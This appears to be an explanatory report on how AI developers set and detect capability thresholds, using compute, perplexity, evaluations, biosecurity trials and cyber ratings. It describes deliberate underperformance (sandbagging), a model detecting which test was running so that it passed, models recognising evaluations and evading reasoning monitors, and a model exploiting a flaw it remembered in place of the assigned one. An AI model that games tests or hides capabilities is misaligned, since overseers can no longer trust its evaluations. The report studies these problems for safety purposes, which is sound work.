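The overall pace of progress can also change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had clearly sped up on three measures: the index, a combined mathematics score, and METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Two straight lines fitted these three measures best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the older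 models.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. With only about a year of earlier data, Epoch could have missed a change. The three measures that did show acceleration all focus on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models by trial and error. It is therefore unclear whether other abilities, such as giving practical advice in a laboratory, sped up as much.

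This jump came with a new way of training models, so a developer could not have found it by plotting model size against ability. A company that had based its safety margin on the pace of progress in 2023 would have seen models cross it much sooner than planned.

With only a few models, people can disagree about whether the same points show a jump or a steeper slope. METR had argued against a jump alone as the explanation for Anthropic's capability scores. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of those scores several ways and found that a jump at the first of Anthropic's large Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fitted quite well.

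### Limits on training compute

Regulators can avoid this argument by drawing a line on something easier to count. The usual choice is training compute. For most language models, engineers can estimate the number of operations with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one), which took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ in the revoked US executive order. California's Senate Bill 53 also uses 10²⁶, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training.

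A developer can calculate how much computation a training run will use before it starts. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ operations in a month and 10²⁶ in about ten months. The EU can therefore ask developers to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will reach its compute threshold. No test of dangerous abilities provides warning as early or as exact as this.

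But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same compute. By the formula above, the base model for DeepSeek's R1 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Outside estimates put the original GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, yet R1 was much better at mathematics and programming. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations, in many cases far less. A threshold at 10²⁶ would have missed these models, including some that had advanced the frontier.

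Training compute also doesn't measure what a model has learned or how people use it. Because of the first problem, the US executive order set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A limit on training compute also doesn't count the compute a reasoning model uses after training, when it works longer on a problem.

These faults matter less if the line is used only to choose which models to examine more closely. The EU lets a developer argue that a model above 10²⁵ poses no systemic risk, and lets the European Commission designate models below it as posing systemic risk.

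### What perplexity measures

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different quantity, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity reflects improvements in training methods as well as the amount of compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that a METR employee, speaking personally, considered it a much better basis than compute for this reason.

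Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next token in a huge collection of text. This stage is called pretraining. To measure the result, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, researchers might give the model "I really like" and look up the probability it assigned to the actual next word, "chocolate". They do this for every token in a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

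log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

This number is also called the loss. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative logarithms would be 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, with an average of 1.39. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this average, which here gives 4, so the model's uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower values are better. The text must be new to the model, or the model could score well by having memorised it.

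### OpenAI's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. He thinks modern AI's many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. Tests of particular skills soon become too easy, while the scale for perplexity has stayed the same for years.

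OpenAI also published its own record, measured on its internal source code. KIberblick's German article *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the main values and what Pachocki associated with each. The perplexities in the third column follow from those values.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
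| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | Under 0.80 | Under 2.23 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" in the last range, but he doesn't know which ones, and he thinks nobody may be testing for them yet. He therefore proposed common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Once developers reached the milestone, a further limit would apply.

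This if-then commitment is unusual because its trigger is a general level of ability rather than a particular danger, and the response it requires is a scientific advance. A company can schedule work on server security, but it can't be sure when researchers will learn to monitor a model properly, or how they will know that they have. In a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that anyone would soon find strong evidence that it was safe to continue.

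Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea a week later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

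Neither essay gives a number for the first limit. Pachocki offered the range of 0.68 to 0.70 as a forecast, not a limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman also didn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on their essay, called their proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since the proposal was meant to start a negotiation.

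### How to read the loss record

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's record for METR by plotting the loss of OpenAI's models against their release dates and fitting two straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer pace, a developer with a model with a loss of 0.76 would reach Pachocki's next range in about five or six months, compared with around three years at the older pace.

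The bend may not mean that research is now seven times as fast. gw (2026) pointed out in *gw's Shortform*, another series of LessWrong posts, that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Brockman had described the model that arrived around the time of the bend as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, OpenAI was catching up, and the pace should slow once it has used up the backlog. According to *Don't Worry About the Vase*, the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the graph's shape was an artefact of measurement. OpenAI conceded that it had used only a small amount of test text.

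Capability indexes don't show the same bend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR offered a hypothesis on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how well they use several output tokens. Perplexity scores one token at a time, whereas most tests of ability let a model write a long answer. For now, a developer's progress in 2026 looks abrupt or steady depending on the measure, much as in the argument over GPT-3's arithmetic.

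### Objections to a perplexity limit

The score is the loss per token, so it depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 130. If one company's method divides the passage into 130 tokens and another's divides it into 160, their models score 1.00 and 0.81. This gap is as large as the improvement from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's recent models. Davidmanheim warned that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the line. OpenAI staff replied that this would be easy to adjust for, and it probably would be, for instance by dividing the loss by the number of characters.

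Choosing the text is a harder problem. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, which it presumably won't give to competitors, and a published test text could end up in everyone's training data. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can compare the shape of Anthropic's curve with OpenAI's but not the height, because Anthropic's loss record, released on 4 December, used different data and units. An outside body could test every company's models on a secret text, if the companies let it.

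The most serious objection is that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In this second stage, a model learns to reason and write code by practising tasks and getting rewards for doing well. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, but his examples are hard to dismiss. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability scale, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

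Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this gap from 19 open-weight reasoning models. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and the perplexity of its base model. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight reasoning models overall. A cap on perplexity would therefore at most halve the pace of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies. It might not, because a cap would give companies a strong incentive to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

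Kaplan also saw a danger in that shift. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue rewards in ways its developers didn't intend, and 凤凰网 reported that flawed training tasks had contributed to some of Anthropic's recent incidents. A limit that pushed companies towards this kind of training could slow progress and make the resulting models harder to trust.

Companies normally want to score well on tests, but they could also cheat a perplexity limit by deliberately making their models score worse. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some tokens zero probability, but it could still be highly capable. Subtler adjustments would be harder to spot. Davidmanheim thought most other measures would be even easier to manipulate, though he agreed that a determined company could worsen its score.

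Even an honest and comparable score would not identify a specific danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. A developer could leave most of virology out of a model's training text, which would make the model much less useful for biological weapons but barely change its perplexity on computer code. A limit that didn't account for this would give the developer no credit for leaving the virology out.

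Loss figures are also hard to interpret because nobody knows how low loss can go. It can never reach zero, since some text is impossible to predict, such as the name a programmer picks for a file. On OpenAI's code, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining avoidable loss if the lowest possible value were 0.60, but about a sixth if it were 0.30. Equal drops in loss may therefore represent very unequal gains in ability, which makes it hard to choose sensible intervals between limits.

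Kaplan would keep perplexity as one measure among several. According to 凤凰网, he also suggested measuring a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but developers would again have to test for particular abilities, and the ability to evade monitoring could help a model hide the others.

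## How a developer tells that a threshold has been crossed

Developers test for dangerous abilities directly, because no single score, such as compute or perplexity, shows that a model can do a particular dangerous thing. Their tests range from months of laboratory work with volunteers to question sets a model can finish quickly. Developers base most decisions on the quick tests, because they typically have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

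### From the laboratory to the question sheet

Harmless laboratory work that requires the same skills, as in Karnofsky's limit evals, is the closest practical substitute for watching novices try to build a weapon. METR (2026) published an organiser's reflections on the largest public trial of this kind, which ran in the summer of 2025 with 153 novices. The trial cost $1.9 million, and a team of four worked on it for over a year.

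A cheaper trial keeps the volunteers but drops the laboratory. They spend a day or two writing a plan for the whole project, some with the model and some with only the internet, and experts grade the plans. This tests whether the model helps people find and organise information. It gives little evidence of whether they could carry the plan out, because writing a plan requires no manual skill, materials or persistence after a failed experiment.

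Proxy tasks also do without volunteers. Evaluators give the model a long task, such as a design problem that needs specialist software, and grade how close it gets to a working solution. Question sets are simpler still. They can be expensive to write (METR's figures are about $0.4 million for a well-known virology set and $2.9 million for a broader biology set), but a developer can reuse them on every new model.

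Question sets also don't measure how well a user can work with the model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that experts write the questions in technical language. A real novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong.

OpenAI runs quick, automated tests on every model its framework covers. If the scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the company's safety advisory group may conclude that the model hasn't reached a capability threshold. If the evidence is unclear, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.

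### What a pass and a fail can show

In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic distinguishes "rule-out" evaluations, which can show that a model is below a threshold, from "rule-in" evaluations, which can show that it has crossed one. Most of the company's tests are rule-out evaluations. Ruling a capability in requires much harder tasks and usually a trial with human participants.

Failing an easy test is strong evidence that a model is under the line, but passing is only weak evidence that it is over. In an invented example, evaluators start out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that a model is over the line. They give it a test that would be passed by 95 percent of models over the line and 60 percent of models under it. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be over the line, and 190 of those would pass. Of the 800 under the line, 480 would pass. Only 190 of the 670 models that pass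 are over the line, so a pass raises the probability from 20 to 28 percent. Of the 330 that fail, 10 are over the line, so a fail lowers the probability to 3 percent.

The table compares this test with two others, one that nearly every model now passes and one that is hard. All three start from the same 20 percent.

| Test | Models over the line that pass | Models under the line that pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
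|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Worn out | 99% | 95% | 21% | 5% |
| Hard | 50% | 2% | 86% | 11% |

A fail on the worn-out test would still be reassuring, but only about 1 model in 24 would fail it, compared with 1 in 3 for the easy test. Only the hard test can provide strong evidence that a model is dangerous. It is poor at ruling danger out, since half the models over the threshold fail it.

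Adding easy tests helps less when their results are correlated. If a model passed five independent easy tests, the probability would rise to 71 percent. But tests of biological knowledge mostly measure the same thing, so a model that passes one will probably pass the others. METR noted that many benchmark scores are highly correlated even across different fields.

The starting figure also matters, and choosing it takes judgement. After a pass on the easy test, someone who began at 5 percent would move to 8 percent, and someone who began at 50 percent would move to 61 percent. They would still disagree about as much as before. This is awkward for if-then commitments, whose appeal is that people with different expectations can wait for the same evidence.

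### Scores that are too low or too high

All of these calculations depend on the test capturing what the model can do, which requires good elicitation. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

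According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the behaviour of ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and operate software, apparently changed while the outside biosecurity group SecureBio was testing it. The model stopped carrying out long chains of searches and calculations and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores on the questions SecureBio was using fell below those of an older model, o3.

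OpenAI tries to avoid underestimating its models' capabilities by testing versions that almost never refuse dangerous requests and giving them the best tools available. It still treats each result as a lower bound, since users may find better methods after release.

Scores can also be too high. OpenAI initially reported that o3, with access to the web, scored 43 percent on a test of correcting faulty laboratory procedures, just above the median expert's 42 percent. After OpenAI did more to exclude answers that the model could have looked up, the same model scored below the median expert.

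Many question sets have become too easy to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Experts averaged 22.1 percent on a set of virology questions with images, and Anthropic used that figure as its threshold. When it tested Opus 4 in 2025, it already considered the test saturated because the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts. More generally, METR's author wrote that companies had relied on models doing worse than experts, and that the models no longer did.

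Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to deal with because it makes failing an easy test weaker evidence that a model is below the line, and that is the evidence easy tests are best at providing. In the invented example, if one in ten of the models over the line that could pass the easy test failed it on purpose, a model that failed would have an 8 percent chance of being over the line, compared with 3 percent without sandbagging. If three in ten did so, the chance would be 17 percent, and the evaluators would have learned almost nothing from the result.

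To sandbag selectively, a model has to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 gives a small example in which the model, faced with a faulty software test, wrote code that checked which test was running and then produced the error that test expected. The model was taking a shortcut and showed no sign of hiding a dangerous ability. According to developers' reports from late 2026, newer models show signs of recognising evaluations more often. Reading a model's written reasoning has also become a weaker check, because models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

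Under OpenAI's framework, the company can respond to sandbagging by finding a way of testing that overcomes it or by assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. An upper bound is sensible, but a company that relies on one is no longer measuring whether the model has crossed the threshold.

### How wide a safety margin needs to be

A safety margin must cover progress between tests, gains from better elicitation after a test, and further progress while engineers build the safeguards:

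margin = pace × (time between tests + time to build safeguards) + later elicitation gains

Suppose a dangerous ability is scored on a scale, with the threshold at 100 points. The scale and all the figures here are invented. Models gain 2 points a month, the developer tests every three months, safeguards take five months to build, and better prompts and tools add 4 points after a test.

| | First case | Progress twice as fast | Safeguards already built |
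|---|---|---|---|
| Progress between tests | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Later elicitation gains | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Progress during building | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Safety margin | 20 | 36 | 10 |
| Developer must act at | 80 | 64 | 90 |

In the first case, a model might score just under 80 and trigger no alarm. Three months later its successor scores 86, and the developer starts work on safeguards. By the time the safeguards are ready, the latest model scores 96 and users with better tools could bring it to 100, so the margin is just large enough.

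The last column shows the value of early preparation. METR's author thought that the filters companies use against weapons-related requests had probably taken teams of engineers months to develop, and recommended having them ready before a trial shows they are urgently needed. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

Testing less often leaves more time for elicitation but allows more progress between tests. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed elicitation. In the invented example, this change would add 6 points of progress between tests, while even perfect elicitation could uncover only 4 points of hidden capability. The longer interval would make sense only if progress were slower or more capability were hidden.

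Real developers can't do this calculation for most dangers because they have no agreed scale for measuring them. When Anthropic's policy still included a sixfold compute buffer, the company relied in one area on observation and rough predictions instead of tests designed to establish that buffer. It thought the risk was minimal as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale.

### Claude Opus 4 and the first ASL-3 safeguards

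Anthropic had to make a decision of this kind in May 2025, before it released Claude Opus 4. A model would cross the threshold, and require the company's ASL-3 safeguards, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

One piece of evidence was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans. People who had only the internet scored 25 percent on average. Those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63 percent, or 2.53 times the internet-only score. Those who had Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, averaged 42 percent, or 1.70 times the internet-only score. All the participants made critical errors.

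Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, so Anthropic could have cleared the model by applying its thresholds mechanically, but it judged the result too close. This caution was reasonable because the groups were so small. If the internet-only group had averaged 22 percent, the same score of 63 would have given a ratio of 2.86, which is above the 2.8 threshold.

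No model could have reached the upper figure, a ratio of 5, because the internet-only group scored 25 percent and a perfect score would have been only four times that. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that meant a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible, since the largest possible gain was 75. On those readings, the trial could have shown that a model was below the threshold or left the question open, but it could not have confirmed that a model had crossed it.

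The other tests pointed in several directions:

| Test | Line Anthropic had set | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 times acceptable; 5 times or more a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| First long virology task | Under 50% rules out; over 80% rules in | 83% |
| Second long virology task | The same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 22.1% | Above it, like earlier models |
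| Weapons knowledge questions | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% | Beat them on 17 of 33 |

Opus 4 exceeded the thresholds set for the first virology task and for the questions with images. It fell between the two thresholds for the second virology task, just below the lower threshold for the planning trial, and well short of the threshold for the weapons questions. It did slightly worse on the weapons questions than Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them, though Anthropic considered the marking unreliable.

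Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 without having determined whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time required stronger protection both for a model that had reached a threshold and for one that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below it. Anthropic could still rule out the next level up, and it reserved the right to relax the safeguards if later tests showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

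The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI programs that monitor users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights. One limited how fast data could leave the company's servers, so that copying files as large as the weights would take a thief a long time. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing these measures even though its latest model at the time, Sonnet 3.7, did not require them.

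### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

In July 2025, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High for biological and chemical risk, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its definition of High. The model did better than four-fifths of experts with doctorates on questions about practical knowledge that is rarely written down, but worse than the median expert on a test of correcting faulty procedures. Biosecurity specialists who tried it thought that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills, and that the model's mistakes could set back even people with some experience by months.

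OpenAI acted anyway because its previous models had already been close to the threshold. Each recent improvement might look minor, but together such improvements could take a model past it. This is a good way to handle gradual progress, since a company that waited for one clearly decisive step might never act. It also means that OpenAI chose when to stop waiting, and could have given the High rating one model earlier or later.

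Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who said that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though nobody could be sure it was dangerous. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating, again without definitive evidence.

### The wet-lab trial and the "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot in 2024 and found no sign that Claude helped, but only eight people took part, and everyone did surprisingly well on fairly basic tasks. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic announced that it was co-sponsoring a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

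In a trial, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people in the Boston area, who had little or no laboratory experience, to two groups. One group had the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, while the other had only the internet. All the volunteers received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models, but no training in the laboratory work. For eight weeks they worked on harmless versions of tasks involved in making a virus.

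The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The models available to the AI group included Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had activated ASL-3.

AI may still have helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. An analysis added after the trial pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chance of success.

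It is also unclear how much of the shortfall was due to the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. More practised users might have done better, but the people who used AI most were no more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

Hong and colleagues published the results of their wet-lab trial on 18 February 2026. Four new frontier models had come out while the trial was running, and Anthropic had since moved on to Claude Opus 4.6. Six days later, Anthropic used biology to illustrate what it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The trial had not settled whether the risk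 was high or low, partly because more powerful models arrive before such studies finish.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence it could take to governments and rival companies, but its own uncertainty made the case weak. The trial still had some effect on opinion. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved noticeably closer together after the forecasters saw the results and one another's estimates. The forecasters also said that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, they would expect human-caused outbreaks to become twice as likely. Agreeing in advance on what a result would mean could make the next trial more persuasive, whatever the result.

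Under a METR proposal, such trials would run about twice a year to check whether the quick tests still track real ability. Companies would release models in the meantime and tighten the safeguards if a trial went badly. A developer can tighten safeguards after release only if it has not published the model's weights.

### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

Developers can turn on safeguards when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI both did so in 2025, and it probably made their models safer than waiting for proof would have. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's rating as an example for other developers. Anthropic found that it could meet the ASL-3 standard at a reasonable cost.

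Safeguards also affect people with legitimate questions. Anthropic acknowledged in May 2025 that its classifiers would sometimes block harmless requests and would moderately increase the computing power needed to run the model. Later safeguards were broader, and Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Claude Fable 5 handed a very broad range of biology questions to a weaker model. By September 2026, Anthropic was releasing its best model in two forms with different levels of safeguards, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The general version, Fable, would not perform certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

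These costs tend to be permanent. Once a model has passed all the easy tests, its successors will usually pass them too, and the developer can't rule out that any of them has crossed the threshold. The threshold then no longer separates models that need safeguards from models that don't, and the if-then commitment ends up requiring safeguards for every new frontier model. That may be acceptable if the safeguard is only moderately expensive.

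Requiring safeguards whenever a company can't rule out a danger is much harder to accept at higher thresholds. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND's judgement that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". A company that had to provide such protection whenever it couldn't rule out a danger might have to stop altogether. Anthropic gave this difficulty as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026, when it also removed its commitment to pause.

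Precaution also persuades outsiders less than proof would. A company that says it cannot rule out a danger has explained its own behaviour, but a rival with the same test results can truthfully reply that nobody has shown any danger. A regulator then has to decide whether to impose costs on both companies because of a doubt. The doubt may be reason enough, but that depends on how much risk is acceptable, which cannot be determined from the test results.

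Activating a safeguard also does not guarantee that it covers everyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Despite Anthropic's early decision about the threshold, the blocking classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, though outside vendors had vetted them.

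### Judging thresholds for AI research

In 2026 Anthropic had the same difficulty with its AI research threshold, which a model crosses if it can automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, much as it had activated ASL-3 without deciding that Opus 4 required it.

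Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development in any field was very low. An outside review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, drew on unpublished material from the company and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR's objection was to the argument, and the conclusion may still be right.

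As models outgrew the older tests, Anthropic turned to broader evidence. Its July system card for Claude Opus 5 drew on the trend in the company's capability scores, internal measures, and a comparison with a stronger model. In September, Anthropic also compared Mythos 5.1 with human researchers. A trend can show that progress is speeding up, but not whether a particular model could replace a particular researcher.

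METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November and thought, though it was uncertain, that the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development. METR had access to the model and found a substantial improvement on tasks whose results a computer can check. That finding rested mainly on a test of training a small language model quickly, and on a questionnaire and an interview in which Anthropic supplied information. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

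METR had made these observations in September, and it referred readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information. Preferring the later assessment is sensible, because the best evidence about automated research is inside the company: who does which work, how long it takes and how often a person has to step in. Another laboratory could repeat the trial by Hong and colleagues with new volunteers, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat a year of its research without AI to measure the difference in speed.

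Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not met the acceleration threshold, but this did not satisfy every critic. Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the system card's judgement under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here" in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

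## What OpenAI did when a model reached its highest threshold

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the strictest rule in its framework for the first time, because it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cyber attacks. Within four weeks it confirmed the Critical rating and released the model. OpenAI also paused training twice that year, but it did so in response to security incidents, not under this rule.

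### The rule before Astra

Under the April 2025 framework, a model rated High needs safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, since it could do harm without being released, for instance by attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified which safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard.

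Taken alone, the word "specified" would let OpenAI resume work as soon as it had written the standard down, even if it had built no safeguards. Other passages are stricter and require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk throughout development. The natural reading of the whole document is that OpenAI would write the standard and meet it before resuming work.

OpenAI had no Critical standard when it made this promise. The framework gives examples of safeguards for High models only, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. Astra reached Critical while the 2025 version was still in force.

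The framework leaves the final decision inside the company. The safety advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI tested Astra in early August and concluded on the night of the 6th that it could not rule out Critical abilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. Automated monitors would also read Astra's reasoning whenever it acted as an agent and alert security staff to risky behaviour.

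On 18 August OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Some training and testing of Astra now met the requirements, but a "significant number" of jobs were still paused. The company was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to study the models' behavior. In the same post, it announced that it would revise the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI explained that most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical.

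On 28 August, before it had finished rating Astra, OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of the model. On 1 September it said in a single post that Astra met the Critical threshold and that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Ordinary users got a restricted version. A small group of testers got access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities, and other defenders were to get access later.

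### The evidence for the rating

Astra's most striking result was a perfect score on ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the code that fixed it, and has to build a working attack. It gets five attempts and earns full marks if any of them gives it full control of the program. A model that succeeded on half its attempts would therefore earn full marks about 97 percent of the time.

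OpenAI also suspected that the score was too high because Astra could recall flaws from its training. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different one it remembered from training. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0 percent on the new version, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, an article by the Italian technology firm noze.

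The fall from 100 to 39 doesn't show how much Astra had memorised. The newer flaws may be harder, and OpenAI describes the new results as rates of full control, whereas the older score also counts partial progress. ExploitBench is indirect evidence of whether Astra meets OpenAI's Critical definition, because the test supplies the flaws and the definition is largely about finding unknown ones. Astra provided more direct evidence during the new test, when it found and used two zero-day flaws.

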